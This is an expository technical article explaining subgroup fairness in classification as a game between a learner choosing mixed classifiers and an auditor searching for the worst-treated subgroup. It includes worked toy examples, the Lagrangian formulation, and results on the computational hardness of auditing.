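# Auditing a Model Class for Subgroup Unfairness as a Game Between a Learner and an Auditor

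## Subgroup fairness and the vocabulary of the game

Subgroup fairness is a standard for classifiers, programs that accept or reject people, for example when a bank screens loan applicants or a court estimates the risk of reoffending. It requires some rate, such as the fraction of people accepted, to be roughly equal across a very large family of subgroups, including combinations such as black women. Older standards compared only a few broad groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) proposed the standard and a method for meeting it in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. The method is a game in which a learner picks classifiers and an auditor picks the subgroup with the worst disparity.

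In the motivating toy example, half the people are men and half are women, half are black and half are white, and sex and race are independent, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the population. A classifier accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
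| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Black and white together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier accepts half of men, half of women, half of black people and half of white people, but no black women and no white men. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party, and they stress that it can happen without anyone intending it. Comparing error rates by race or gender alone can miss the same pattern. Suppose a coin flip, independent of race and gender, decides who deserves acceptance. Among the people who deserve rejection, the classifier wrongly accepts half of the men, half of the women and half of each race, but all of the black men and none of the black women.

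In the terms of *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), the classifier satisfies marginal fairness, which looks at one protected feature at a time, but not intersectional fairness, which looks at combinations. According to Foulds, Islam and colleagues in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018), Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in the 1980s for the idea that sexism and racism together harm black women by more than the sum of the two. Milder versions of the toy case occur in practice. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screening, found that the effect of a candidate's race depended on the candidate's gender when two versions of Google's Gemini assessed résumés for human-resources jobs. The interaction was statistically significant for both versions (p = 0.023 and p = 0.029).

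### Share times gap

To put a number on the complaint, Kearns and colleagues multiply two quantities. For a classifier D and a subgroup g,

subgroup violation = (share of the population in g) × |acceptance rate in g − overall acceptance rate|

D satisfies statistical parity subgroup fairness if this product is at most a chosen tolerance γ for every subgroup in the family. In the toy population, each of the four combinations has a share of 1/4 and a gap of 1/2, which gives a violation of 0.125. Men as a whole have a gap of zero, so their violation is zero. Favourable treatment also counts because the formula takes the absolute value of the gap. Black men, all of whom get in, have the same violation of 0.125 as black women.

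False positive subgroup fairness also multiplies a share by a gap, but it applies only to people whose true label is negative, such as defendants who would not reoffend. The gap is the difference between the false positive rate in g (the fraction of its negatives whom D wrongly labels positive) and the overall false positive rate. The share is the fraction of the whole population that both belongs to g and has a negative label. With coin-flip labels, black women with negative labels make up 1/8 of the toy population, so their violation is 1/8 × 1/2, or 0.0625.

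As a realistic example, a subgroup that makes up 10% of the population and whose rate is 20 percentage points away from the overall rate has a violation of 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by the same four researchers, uses this interpretation. A 4-point gap in a subgroup that covers half the population also gives a violation of 0.02, so γ alone does not distinguish the two cases.

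The violation multiplies each subgroup's gap by its share of the population because rates measured on small groups are noisy. A rate measured on five people jumps by 20 points whenever one prediction changes, so under a rule about raw gaps, whether a small subgroup passed would depend largely on luck. The product is much steadier. Share times acceptance rate is the fraction of the whole population who are in g and whom D accepts, and in a sample of 1,000 people one changed prediction moves the violation by at most a thousandth, however small g is. Better classifiers have not removed the noise problem. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes how, as intersections get finer, the uncertainty of the estimate eventually exceeds the disparity it is meant to measure. It proposes a different remedy, which is to compute a confidence interval for each subgroup's gap and count only the part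 of the gap that sampling noise cannot explain.

Weighting by share reduces protection for minorities. Foulds and colleagues consider a classifier that accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, the formula gives a violation of 0.175. If it is 1% of the population, the violation drops to about 0.007, with the same acceptance rates. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that a gap can never exceed 100 points, so a subgroup whose share is smaller than the tolerance has essentially no protection. They also object that collecting more data on a badly served group raises its share, and therefore the measured violation, so a developer can look fairer by leaving that group under-represented.

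These objections are arithmetically correct. In the toy case, the classifier that rejects every black woman passes at a tolerance of 0.125. But Foulds and colleagues concede that dropping the share from the measure would forfeit the guarantee that a violation measured on a sample carries over to the population. If the share stays, the choice of γ also sets the smallest subgroup that the standard can protect. A tolerance of 0.02, for example, cannot protect a subgroup that makes up less than 2% of the population.

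### Which subgroups count

No useful classifier could be fair to every possible subgroup. If a classifier wrongly accepts anyone, the people it wrongly accepts form a subgroup with a false positive rate of 100%, far above the overall rate. Kearns and colleagues compare calling this unfair to overfitting, the error of mistaking accidents in the data for a pattern.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) reach the same conclusion by a different argument in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. Suppose an auditor waits until the outcomes are known, then picks out a set of people who did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have neglected them, or they may have been lucky, and the auditor cannot tell which from the set alone. Accuracy on every conceivable set would require perfect prediction, which nobody can achieve from a small sample. A complaint is therefore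 fair only if someone could have identified the group before the outcomes were known.

Both groups of researchers therefore fix the family of subgroups in advance. For Kearns and colleagues, this family is the subgroup class G, a set of yes/no functions of the protected attributes, each indicating whether a given person belongs to a subgroup. The functions don't use the person's true label or the classifier's decision, so the people wrongly accepted can't be a subgroup unless the protected attributes happen to identify them. G could contain all conjunctions, such as "black and female". Kearns and colleagues point to Facebook's hate speech policy of the time, which protected any group definable as a conjunction of protected attributes. G could instead contain all linear threshold rules, which give each attribute a weight, add up the weighted values and include everyone whose total passes a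 cutoff.

G can be large, since 20 yes/no attributes yield 2^20, or about a million, conjunctions. The amount of data needed depends on the richness of the class, which learning theorists measure by its VC dimension, the largest number of people whom the functions in the class can divide into yes and no in every possible way. To estimate all the violations to within ε, Kearns and colleagues need a sample that grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimensions of G and of the set of classifiers, divided by ε². For the million conjunctions, that means a number of examples proportional to 20 rather than to a million. This is possible because each violation is weighted by the group's share of the population, so the sample has to pin down only the product of share and gap, not the raw gap in a tiny group. Searching a million subgroups for the worst one is a separate, computational problem.

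### One classifier or a whole class

An audit usually concerns one fixed classifier. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), for example, an auditor queries a model's owner and uses the answers to estimate the model's fairness violation across groups. If the model fails, the audit does not show whether its developer could have chosen a better one.

Settling that requires a statement about the hypothesis class, H, the set of classifiers from which the developer could have chosen, such as all linear threshold rules on the applicants' features or all decision trees of a certain depth. Checking the members of H one at a time is not enough, because a random mixture of them can meet the tolerance even when every member fails. Suppose that H contains only two classifiers, the one from the toy example and its mirror image, which accepts black women and white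 men. Each has a violation of 0.125 on all four combinations, so both fail at a tolerance of 0.05. But if a fair coin toss decides which classifier to apply to each applicant, every applicant has a 50% chance of acceptance and every violation is zero.

A mixed classifier is a probability distribution over the classifiers in H, with a new classifier drawn for each prediction. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) call it a randomized classifier in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. They allow such mixtures because they can achieve better combinations of accuracy and fairness than single classifiers. Mixing helps because gaps in opposite directions cancel. For the applicant, fairness then means equal odds before the draw. If the bank tossed the coin once and used the chosen classifier for everybody, it would be applying one of the two gerrymandered rules.

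H usually contains a fair classifier, since Kearns and colleagues assume that it includes one that gives everyone the same answer. Such a classifier has no gaps between subgroups, but it is useless. The informative quantity is the best fair error, OPT, which is the lowest error that any mixed classifier over H can achieve while keeping every subgroup violation within γ. If OPT is close to the error of the best unconstrained classifier, a developer with an unfair model could have chosen a fairer one with little loss of accuracy. If OPT is much higher, the problem is in H or the data, and the developer needs different features or a different kind of model.

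### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

Finding OPT means searching over all mixtures while checking every subgroup, and these two searches have opposing aims. Game theory has tools for this kind of problem. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, describe a two-player game as a table of numbers. One player chooses a row, the other simultaneously chooses a column, and the entry where they meet is the row player's loss. The game is zero-sum if the column player tries to maximize that loss. In their table for rock, paper, scissors, the row player's loss is 1 for a defeat, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a win.

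A pure strategy is a single row or column. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over rows or over columns, and it matters most when one player has to move first. A row player who announces "rock" will lose 1 to paper, but one who announces "each with probability one third" has an expected loss of 1/2 whatever the opponent does.

Moving second looks like an advantage, since the second player can tailor a reply. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that with mixed strategies the advantage vanishes. Write M(P, Q) for the expected loss when the row player uses the mixed strategy P and the column player uses Q. The minimax theorem states that

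min over P of (max over Q of M(P, Q)) = max over Q of (min over P of M(P, Q))

On the left the row player commits first and the column player replies, and on the right the order is reversed. Both sides equal the value of the game, which is 1/2 for rock, paper, scissors.

In the fairness game, the learner chooses rows and the auditor chooses columns. Each row is a classifier in H, so a mixed strategy for the learner is a mixed classifier. Each column is a subgroup in G together with a direction, too high or too low, and the auditor may also choose no subgroup. The learner's loss is classification error plus a penalty for the unfairness the auditor identifies. H and G may be infinite, but on a data set of n people, two classifiers that give the same n answers are interchangeable, as are two subgroups with the same members. Kearns and colleagues use this to reduce the payoff table to a finite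 one.

When the learner moves first, it publishes a mixed classifier and the auditor searches G for its worst subgroup, which is the test a regulator would want to run. When the auditor moves first, it fixes the subgroups to watch and the weight on each, and the learner only has to find the classifier with the lowest total loss under those weights. By the theorem, both orders give the same value. A good choice of weights therefore gives a lower bound on the loss of every mixture over H, so there is no need to list the mixtures.

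A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Exact equilibria are often impractical to compute for tables of this size, so Agarwal and colleagues look for an approximate equilibrium, a pair from which neither player can gain more than a small fixed number ν by switching alone. In rock, paper, scissors, suppose the row player chooses rock with probability 0.4 and the other two with probability 0.3 each, against an opponent who mixes evenly. The row player's expected loss is 1/2, and the row player cannot lower it. The opponent can raise it to 0.55 by always playing paper, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium with ν = 0.05.

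Agarwal and colleagues presented a first version of their work at a 2017 workshop. They framed fairness for a short list of protected groups as a game and solved it with Freund and Schapire's method of repeated play. In a July 2018 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kearns and colleagues extended the game to families of subgroups too large to list. Independently, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, which similarly requires predicted probabilities to be accurate on every subgroup in a rich family.

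## The payoff: error plus a price on unfairness

The penalty in the learner's loss comes from the constrained problem that defines OPT, the best fair error. Kearns and colleagues write that problem as a minimization:

minimize err(D) over all mixed classifiers D

subject to share(g) × |rate(D, g) − rate(D)| ≤ γ for every subgroup g in G

Here err(D) is the probability that D gives a person the wrong label, rate(D) is the overall acceptance rate, rate(D, g) is the acceptance rate in g, and share(g) is g's share of the population. For false positive subgroup fairness, the rates and the share count only people with negative labels, and the derivation is otherwise the same. Agarwal and colleagues note that their results also hold when any average loss between 0 and 1 replaces error in the objective, so a lender could count an unpaid loan as worse than turning away a customer who would have repaid.

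### From infinite classes to a finite list

The payoff table is finite because the only thing that matters about a rule is its labeling, the list of n yes/no answers it gives on a data set of n people. There are 2^n possible labelings, but most classes produce only a small fraction of them. For example, if 1,000 applicants have different credit scores, the rules that accept everyone above some cutoff produce only 1,001 of the 2^1000 possible labelings, because the cutoff can fall in only 1,001 places.

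Sauer's lemma, a standard result in learning theory, generalizes this count. A class of VC dimension d produces at most on the order of n^d labelings of n people. One data set that Kearns and colleagues use describes 1,994 US communities, and they define subgroups by linear threshold rules over 18 protected attributes, a class of VC dimension 19. Here the lemma gives at most about 4 × 10^45 distinct subgroups, against roughly 10^600 conceivable ones. That is still too many to list, but the methods for solving the game never list them. The number only has to be finite, which Kearns and colleagues use to guarantee that the order of the players' moves does not matter.

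### Why mixing makes the problem linear

A mixed classifier D picks each classifier h with some probability D(h). Its error is the average of the classifiers' errors, weighted by those probabilities. The same is true of its acceptance rate in a subgroup, because the subgroup has the same members whichever classifier is picked. Error and acceptance rates are therefore linear in the probabilities, and linear problems have a well-developed theory.

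The absolute value in the constraint is not linear. In an even mixture of the gerrymandered classifier and its mirror image, the signed gaps for black men, +50 and −50 points, average to zero, which is the mixture's true gap, while the absolute gaps average to 50 points. Kearns and colleagues therefore replace each constraint with a pair of signed ones, one for each direction:

under(D, g) = share(g) × [rate(D) − rate(D, g)] − γ

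over(D, g) = share(g) × [rate(D, g) − rate(D)] − γ

The quantity under(D, g), written Φ+ in the paper, is positive when D accepts too few members of g, and over(D, g), written Φ−, is positive when D accepts too many, in each case by more than the tolerance γ allows. D is fair at tolerance γ if neither quantity is positive for any subgroup. Minimizing error over fair D is a linear program, the minimization of a linear quantity under linear constraints, with one variable for each labeling in H and two constraints for each subgroup.

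### From constraints to prices

A standard way to handle constraints is to drop them and charge for breaking them. Each constraint gets a multiplier λ, a number that is zero or positive, and the sum of error and charges is the Lagrangian:

L(D, λ) = err(D) + Σ over g of [λ_under(g) × under(D, g) + λ_over(g) × over(D, g)]

A multiplier sets how much exceeding a fairness tolerance counts, in units of error. If the multiplier on over-acceptance of black men is 4, then exceeding the tolerance by 0.01 adds as much to the Lagrangian as misclassifying another 4% of the population. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the Lagrangian as the learner's loss and the auditor's gain once both have chosen.

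Suppose first that the auditor may set any prices at all. If D meets every constraint, all the signed violations are zero or negative, so any positive price would at best leave the learner's bill unchanged. The auditor then does best with prices of zero, and the learner pays err(D). If D breaks some constraint, the auditor can raise its price without limit, and the bill grows without limit too. A learner who moves first against such an auditor must therefore choose a fair mixture, and the cheapest one costs OPT. By Sion's minimax theorem, a generalization of von Neumann's, the order of moves makes no difference:

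min over D of (max over λ of L(D, λ)) = max over λ of (min over D of L(D, λ)) = OPT

If the multipliers that penalize unfairness had no limit, the learner's loss in a single round could be arbitrarily large, which causes trouble for an algorithm that plays the game round by round. Kearns and colleagues therefore cap the sum of the multipliers at C. Agarwal and colleagues use the same kind of cap, and in their analysis the number of rounds the algorithm may need grows with the square of the cap.

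The cap also determines the auditor's pure strategies. The Lagrangian is linear in the prices, so against any given mixture the auditor loses nothing by going to an extreme, which means either charging for nothing or putting the whole budget C on one constraint. The learner's pure strategies are the classifiers in H. The payoff table then has three kinds of entry:

U(h, no action) = err(h)

U(h, penalize under-acceptance of g) = err(h) + C × under(h, g)

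U(h, penalize over-acceptance of g) = err(h) + C × over(h, g)

Any other set of prices within the cap is a mixed strategy over these moves. For example, if C = 10, the auditor can set a price of 3 on one constraint and 1 on another by penalizing the first with probability 0.3, the second with probability 0.1, and neither with probability 0.6.

### The four-cell example as a game

The toy population is the same as before, but the label now follows the gerrymandered pattern, so all the black men and white women should get in and nobody else. The most accurate classifier is then also the unfair one, so accuracy and fairness conflict.

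H contains three classifiers. One copies the label, one accepts everyone and one rejects everyone. G contains the four intersections, so the auditor has nine pure strategies, two directions for each subgroup plus no action. The standard is statistical parity with γ = 0.025, and the cap is C = 10. These are the learner's losses against three of the nine strategies:

| Learner's classifier | No action | Penalize over-acceptance of black men | Penalize under-acceptance of black men |
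|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the label | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Accept everyone | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reject everyone | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The copying classifier makes no errors, so the payoff is 0 if the auditor takes no action. Its violation on black men is 0.125, as before, which is 0.1 above the tolerance. At a price of 10, the payoff is 10 × 0.1 = 1.

A constant classifier is wrong about half the population and has no gaps, so its signed violation is 0 − 0.025 = −0.025. At a price of 10, this unused tolerance lowers its payoff from 0.5 to 0.25. The auditor can always avoid this reduction by taking no action.

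Penalizing under-acceptance of black men is a mistake for the auditor, because it leaves the learner with a lower loss than doing nothing does in every row. Penalizing over-acceptance of white women, under-acceptance of black women or under-acceptance of white men has the same payoffs as penalizing over-acceptance of black men. The game therefore reduces to two choices for each side. The learner copies or uses a constant classifier, and the auditor penalizes over-acceptance of black men or does nothing.

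No pair of pure strategies is stable. If the learner copies, the auditor penalizes. The learner then prefers a constant classifier, so the auditor stops penalizing because the penalty term now lowers the learner's loss, and the learner goes back to copying. At equilibrium, each player mixes strategies so that the other gains nothing by switching.

Let p be the learner's probability of copying. The learner's expected loss is

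0.5 × (1 − p) if the auditor takes no action

p + 0.25 × (1 − p) if the auditor penalizes

The learner's expected loss is the same with or without the penalty when it copies with probability p = 0.2. Let q be the probability that the auditor penalizes. Copying then has expected loss q, and a constant classifier has expected loss 0.5 × (1 − q) + 0.25 × q. These are equal at q = 0.4, so the learner's expected loss is 0.4, which is the value of the game. The auditor's average price on unfairness is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

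The learner's mixture is the best fair classifier over H. It copies the label with probability 0.2 and otherwise uses a constant classifier, so it errs on 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of people. If it divides the remaining 0.8 evenly between accepting everyone and rejecting everyone, it accepts black men and white women 60% of the time, and black women and white men 40% of the time. Each subgroup's acceptance rate is 10 points from the overall rate of 50%. Weighted by the subgroup's 1/4 share of the population, that gap is 1/4 × 0.10 = 0.025, which is exactly the tolerance.

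The price of 4 is the rate at which the best fair error falls as the tolerance γ increases. For γ between 0 and 0.125, the best fair error in this example is 0.5 − 4γ, so each extra 0.01 of tolerance lowers the error by 0.04. At γ = 0.125, the copying classifier meets the fairness standard and the error is zero.

Agarwal and colleagues note that an equilibrium mixture uses only classifiers that are best responses to the equilibrium prices. At a price of 4, copying has a payoff of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and a constant classifier has a payoff of 0.5 − 4 × 0.025 = 0.4. The learner is therefore indifferent among all three classifiers, and only the auditor's possible reply fixes the probability of copying at 0.2. A developer who insisted on a single classifier from H would have to choose between a violation five times the tolerance and an error of 50%.

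Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) study this failure of single models more generally in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*. Their games may also have no pair of pure strategies that is stable for both players, although a mixed equilibrium exists under general conditions. They prove that a problem with m constraints needs a mixture of at most m + 1 models. The example has eight constraints, so the bound is nine classifiers, but two are enough.

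### When the auditor can name only broad groups

Now let G contain only men, women, black people and white people. The copying classifier accepts half of each group, so every gap is zero and every signed violation is −0.025. Whichever group the auditor penalizes, the payoff is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for copying and 0.25 for a constant classifier. Both payoffs are lower than without a penalty, so the auditor never penalizes a group. The learner therefore copies the label with probability 1, which means it accepts no black women, and the value of the game is 0.

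Changing the auditor's list of columns, with the learner's side and the data held fixed, moves the best fair error from 0.4 to 0. A low OPT therefore means little unless we know which subgroups the auditor could choose.

### How large the cap must be

If the cap C is too low, the learner does best by choosing an unfair classifier. With C = 2, the payoff, which the learner minimizes, is at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for the copying classifier and at least 0.5 − 2 × 0.025 = 0.45 for a constant classifier. The learner therefore always copies and accepts the penalty, whatever the auditor does.

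| Cap C | Copying, if penalized | Constant classifier, if penalized | Probability of copying at equilibrium | Auditor acts with probability | Largest subgroup violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.025 |

The equilibrium price is 4. When C is below 4, the auditor cannot set a price high enough to deter copying. At C = 4, the learner is indifferent, so a mixture that breaks the constraint has the same payoff as the fair one. When C is above 4, the learner's solution stays the same and the auditor acts less often, which keeps the average price at 4.

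In a real problem nobody knows the equilibrium multipliers beforehand, and Kearns and colleagues remark that they have no general bound on them. Cotter and colleagues prove a bound for problems in which some model satisfies every constraint by a margin. Apart from a small approximation term, the sum of the multipliers is at most the range of the objective divided by that margin. In the example, the error ranges from 0 to 0.5 and the constant classifiers satisfy every constraint by a margin of 0.025, so the bound is 20.

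Subgroup fairness allows a sharper version of the argument, because Kearns and colleagues assume that H contains a constant classifier. Let T be the sum of the multipliers at the equilibrium of the game without a cap. Under those prices the constant classifier costs its own error minus γT, and no classifier can cost less than OPT. Therefore

T ≤ (error of the constant classifier − OPT) / γ

In the example this gives (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.025 = 4, which is the exact price. A developer who does not know OPT can use zero instead. If a constant classifier errs on 30% of people and γ is 0.005, the equilibrium prices sum to at most 60, and a higher cap does not change the solution. The bound grows as γ shrinks, and it no longer applies at γ = 0, because no classifier's unfairness can then be strictly below the tolerance.

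These are worst-case figures. In their follow-up study, Kearns and colleagues treat C as a nuisance parameter and set it to 10 in every experiment. Larger values did not qualitatively change their findings. If the cap C is lower than the bound requires, the mixture may exceed the tolerance by an amount that shrinks as C grows.

### Which definitions of fairness fit

The derivation used only one property of acceptance rates, namely that the rate of a mixture is the average of the rates of its parts. Agarwal and colleagues state the general condition. A definition fits if it consists of linear inequalities between averages of the form

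E[ t(person, true label, decision) | event ]

where t is a score between 0 and 1, and the event, which picks out the people to average over, does not depend on the classifier. For statistical parity the event is membership of the subgroup. For false positive rates it is membership together with a negative label, and for false negative rates, membership together with a positive label. In each case t records whether the decision was acceptance or rejection. Multiplying by the subgroup's share does no harm, because the share is also the same for every classifier.

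Overall accuracy also fits, with t recording whether the decision was wrong, but constant classifiers are no longer guaranteed to be fair. Accepting everyone is wrong about every person with a negative label, so its error rate differs between subgroups whenever their shares of negative labels differ. An even mixture of accepting everyone and rejecting everyone is still fair because it is wrong about each person half the time.

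Rules about ratios fit too, as Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) show in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*. The requirement that a subgroup's acceptance rate be at least 80% of the overall rate becomes 0.8 × rate(D) − rate(D, g) ≤ 0, which is linear. The US "four-fifths rule" for hiring instead compares each group with the most favored one, and can be written as one such inequality for every ordered pair of groups.

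Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extend the constraints to classifiers with more than two classes and enforce several fairness definitions at once by combining their constraints. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the guarantees become empty if the definitions contradict each other, because no mixture of classifiers can meet them all.

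Solving the game addresses only the fairness definition and the subgroups included in the payoff. Adding more definitions doesn't remove this limit. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if the data of two groups differ at all, a model that meets every criterion on a finite list still violates some other criterion.

Predictive parity does not meet the condition. It requires that, among the people a classifier accepts, the fraction who deserved it be the same in every group, so the event it conditions on, being accepted, changes with the classifier. Suppose that in a group of 100 loan applicants one classifier accepts 10, of whom 9 would repay, and another accepts 90, of whom 45 would repay. Their success rates are 90% and 50%, which average to 70%. But choosing between the two by a fair coin toss accepts 50 people on average, of whom 27 would repay, which is 54%. Calibration,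 which requires predicted probabilities to match actual frequencies, fails for the same reason.

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, show how to fix the problem for predictive parity. The success rate is a ratio of two linear quantities, so a constraint comparing two groups' rates is not linear, but a constraint comparing one group's rate with a fixed number can be written as a linear one. For example, "at least 60% of those accepted would repay" means that the number of accepted repayers minus 0.6 times the number accepted is at least zero. This difference is 9 − 6 = 3 for one classifier, 45 − 54 = −9 for the other, and 27 − 30 = −3 for the mixture, which is the average of the two. Jiang and Dobriban therefore fix a target rate for all groups, solve the resulting linear problem, and repeat this for a grid of targets. *Classification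 with Fairness Constraints* (2018) similarly reduces a broad class of definitions, including predictive parity, to a family of linearly constrained problems. A developer using this approach has to solve a separate game for each target.

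## The auditor's move: finding the worst-treated subgroup

Let M be the largest signed violation for a mixed classifier D, meaning the largest value that under(D, g) or over(D, g) takes for any subgroup g in G. Each constraint adds its multiplier times its signed violation to the penalty, and the multipliers sum to at most C. If M is positive, the auditor's best reply to D is therefore to put all of C on a constraint whose signed violation is M, which gives a penalty of C × M. If M is negative, the best reply is to set every multiplier to zero.

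Finding M is the hard part, because G is usually too large to list. Kearns and colleagues turn the search into a classification problem, for which fast methods exist.

### A cost for each person

D may mix thousands of classifiers, but the auditor needs only one number per person, the probability p_i that D accepts person i. In a data set of n people, share(g) × rate(D, g) is the sum of p_i over the members of g, divided by n. Therefore

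share(g) × [rate(D) − rate(D, g)] = (1/n) × Σ over members i of g of [rate(D) − p_i]

Each member adds a fixed amount to the violation, regardless of who else is in the subgroup. The auditor can therefore treat the search as cost-sensitive classification over G. Each person has one cost for the label "in the subgroup" and another for "out of the subgroup", and the auditor chooses the rule with the lowest total cost.

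| Search | Cost of putting person i in | Cost of leaving person i out |
|---|---|---|
| Most under-accepted subgroup | (p_i − rate(D)) / n | 0 |
| Most over-accepted subgroup | (rate(D) − p_i) / n | 0 |

The auditor runs both searches and takes the subgroup with the lower total cost. It negates that cost to get the subgroup's violation, then subtracts γ to get M. For false positive subgroup fairness, rate(D) is the overall false positive rate, and people with positive labels have zero cost whether or not the subgroup includes them.

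One search is enough if G contains the complement of each of its subgroups. The amounts p_i − rate(D) add up to zero over the whole population, so any excess acceptance in a subgroup is matched by an equal shortfall among the people outside it. Linear threshold rules meet the condition on G, but conjunctions do not, since "everyone except black women" is not a conjunction.

The learner's equilibrium mixture in the four-cell example accepts black men and white women 60% of the time and the other two groups 40% of the time. In a population of 1,000, each black man included in the subgroup adds −0.0001 to the cost when the auditor searches for over-acceptance. All 250 black men together have a cost of −0.025, so their violation is 0.025, exactly the tolerance. If the auditor could choose black men and white women together as one subgroup, the cost would be −0.05 and the mixture would fail. No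 conjunction or linear threshold rule on race and sex defines that subgroup, so whether the mixture passes depends on the choice of G.

### Predicting the decisions from protected attributes

G contains only rules about protected attributes, so the auditor looks for the rule that best predicts, from those attributes alone, whom the learner favors. If race and sex don't help predict a bank's decisions, no subgroup defined by race and sex has a violation.

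The costs also determine each decision's weight in this prediction. When D is a single classifier, an accepted person has weight 1 − rate(D) and a rejected person has weight rate(D). If a bank accepts 10% of applicants, each acceptance counts nine times as much as each rejection. Without these weights, the rule "nobody is in the subgroup" would match 90% of the decisions without identifying any subgroup.

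The auditor needs the protected attributes, the decisions and, for false positive rates, the true labels. Kearns and colleagues point out that the auditor does not need to know which other features the classifier uses, or even that they exist. A regulator could therefore audit a credit scoring company without seeing the consumer data the company buys.

Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, give an exact formula for the link between violation and prediction. Say that D and g agree on a person if D accepts a member of g or rejects a non-member. If decisions and membership were independent, they would agree on a fraction

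chance agreement = rate(D) × share(g) + (1 − rate(D)) × (1 − share(g))

of the population. The actual agreement satisfies

agreement − chance agreement = 2 × share(g) × [rate(D, g) − rate(D)]

The factor of 2 arises because each acceptance inside g beyond what chance would give leaves one more rejection outside it, and both count as agreement. In the toy population, the copying classifier and the subgroup "black men" agree on everyone except white women, so they agree on 75% of people. Chance agreement is 50%, and half the difference is 0.125, the violation from the first section.

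### Why auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning

Agnostic learning means finding a rule that does nearly as well as the best one in the class, even if no rule in the class fits the labels perfectly. Weak agnostic learning requires less. A class is (ε, ε′)-weakly agnostically learnable if there is an efficient algorithm that finds, with high probability, a rule with error at most 1/2 − ε′ whenever some rule in the class has error at most 1/2 − ε. For example, if some rule is right 60% of the time, the algorithm might have to find one that is right 55% of the time.

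If some subgroup has a violation of at least γ, a (γ, γ′)-auditing algorithm must return a subgroup with a violation of at least γ′. If no violation exceeds γ′, it must answer "fair". Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing and weak agnostic learning are equivalent, up to constant factors, when D accepts half of the population and G contains the complement of each subgroup.

To turn a learning algorithm into an auditor:

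1. Label each person with D's decision and discard everything else except the protected attributes.
2. If some subgroup has a violation of γ, then that subgroup or its complement predicts the decisions with accuracy at least 1/2 + γ.
3. The learning algorithm therefore finds a rule with accuracy at least 1/2 + γ − ε.
4. That rule or its complement defines a subgroup with a violation of at least (γ − ε)/2, which the auditor reports.

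We can turn an auditor into a learning algorithm by treating the labels to be learned as a classifier's decisions. If some rule in G predicts the labels with accuracy 1/2 + γ, some subgroup has a violation of at least γ/2. The auditor finds a subgroup with a violation of at least γ/2 − ε, and membership in that subgroup or in its complement predicts the labels with accuracy at least 1/2 + γ/2 − ε.

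Step 4 rests on a short calculation. A rule's accuracy minus 1/2 is the sum of two terms, one for the people the rule puts in the subgroup and one for everybody else:

share(g) × [fraction of g accepted − 1/2] + (1 − share(g)) × [fraction of the rest rejected − 1/2]

Each term is a subgroup violation, so if the sum is at least γ, at least one violation is at least γ/2. The two terms are equal by the formula from Hsu and colleagues. At an acceptance rate of 1/2, chance agreement is 50% for every subgroup, so a violation of v means that the subgroup or its complement has an accuracy of 1/2 + 2v. The same argument applies to false positive rates if the auditor first removes everyone with a positive label.

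At other acceptance rates, chance agreement depends on the subgroup's size, so the best predictor of acceptance may not be the worst-treated subgroup. Weighting the decisions corrects for this, but it also changes the distribution of the data, and some learning algorithms have guarantees only for particular distributions. Hsu and colleagues fix the subgroup's size instead. Among subgroups of equal size, the best predictor of acceptance is the most over-accepted subgroup and the worst predictor is the most under-accepted one. Their auditor repeats the search over a grid of sizes and keeps the largest violation. For linear threshold rules on continuous attributes, a grid of k steps between sizes a and b finds a violation within 2(b − a)/k of the largest in that range, because a small shift of the cutoff turns any subgroup into one whose size is on the grid. With sizes from 10% to 90% and 800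 steps, the gap is at most 0.002.

### What the hardness results rule out

Because the two problems are equivalent, any proof that agnostic learning is hard also shows that auditing is hard. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard complexity assumptions, for some distributions of people no polynomial-time algorithm solves the auditing problem. Their theorem covers conjunctions, linear threshold rules and bounded-degree polynomial threshold rules, for both statistical parity and false positive rates. They rely on several earlier results and do not name a particular cryptographic assumption.

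The 2018 theorem rules out an efficient auditor that works on every data set. The difficult distributions could be contrived, so efficient auditing may still be possible on the data a bank or a court would have. The theorem also concerns how running time grows with the number of protected attributes. If there are few enough subgroups to list, the auditor can check them all.

Hsu and colleagues asked whether auditing becomes easy when the data are well behaved. They assumed the attributes were independent and standard normal, and took G to be all halfspaces (linear threshold rules). Even then, auditing remains hard under an assumption about Learning With Errors (LWE), a problem from cryptography.

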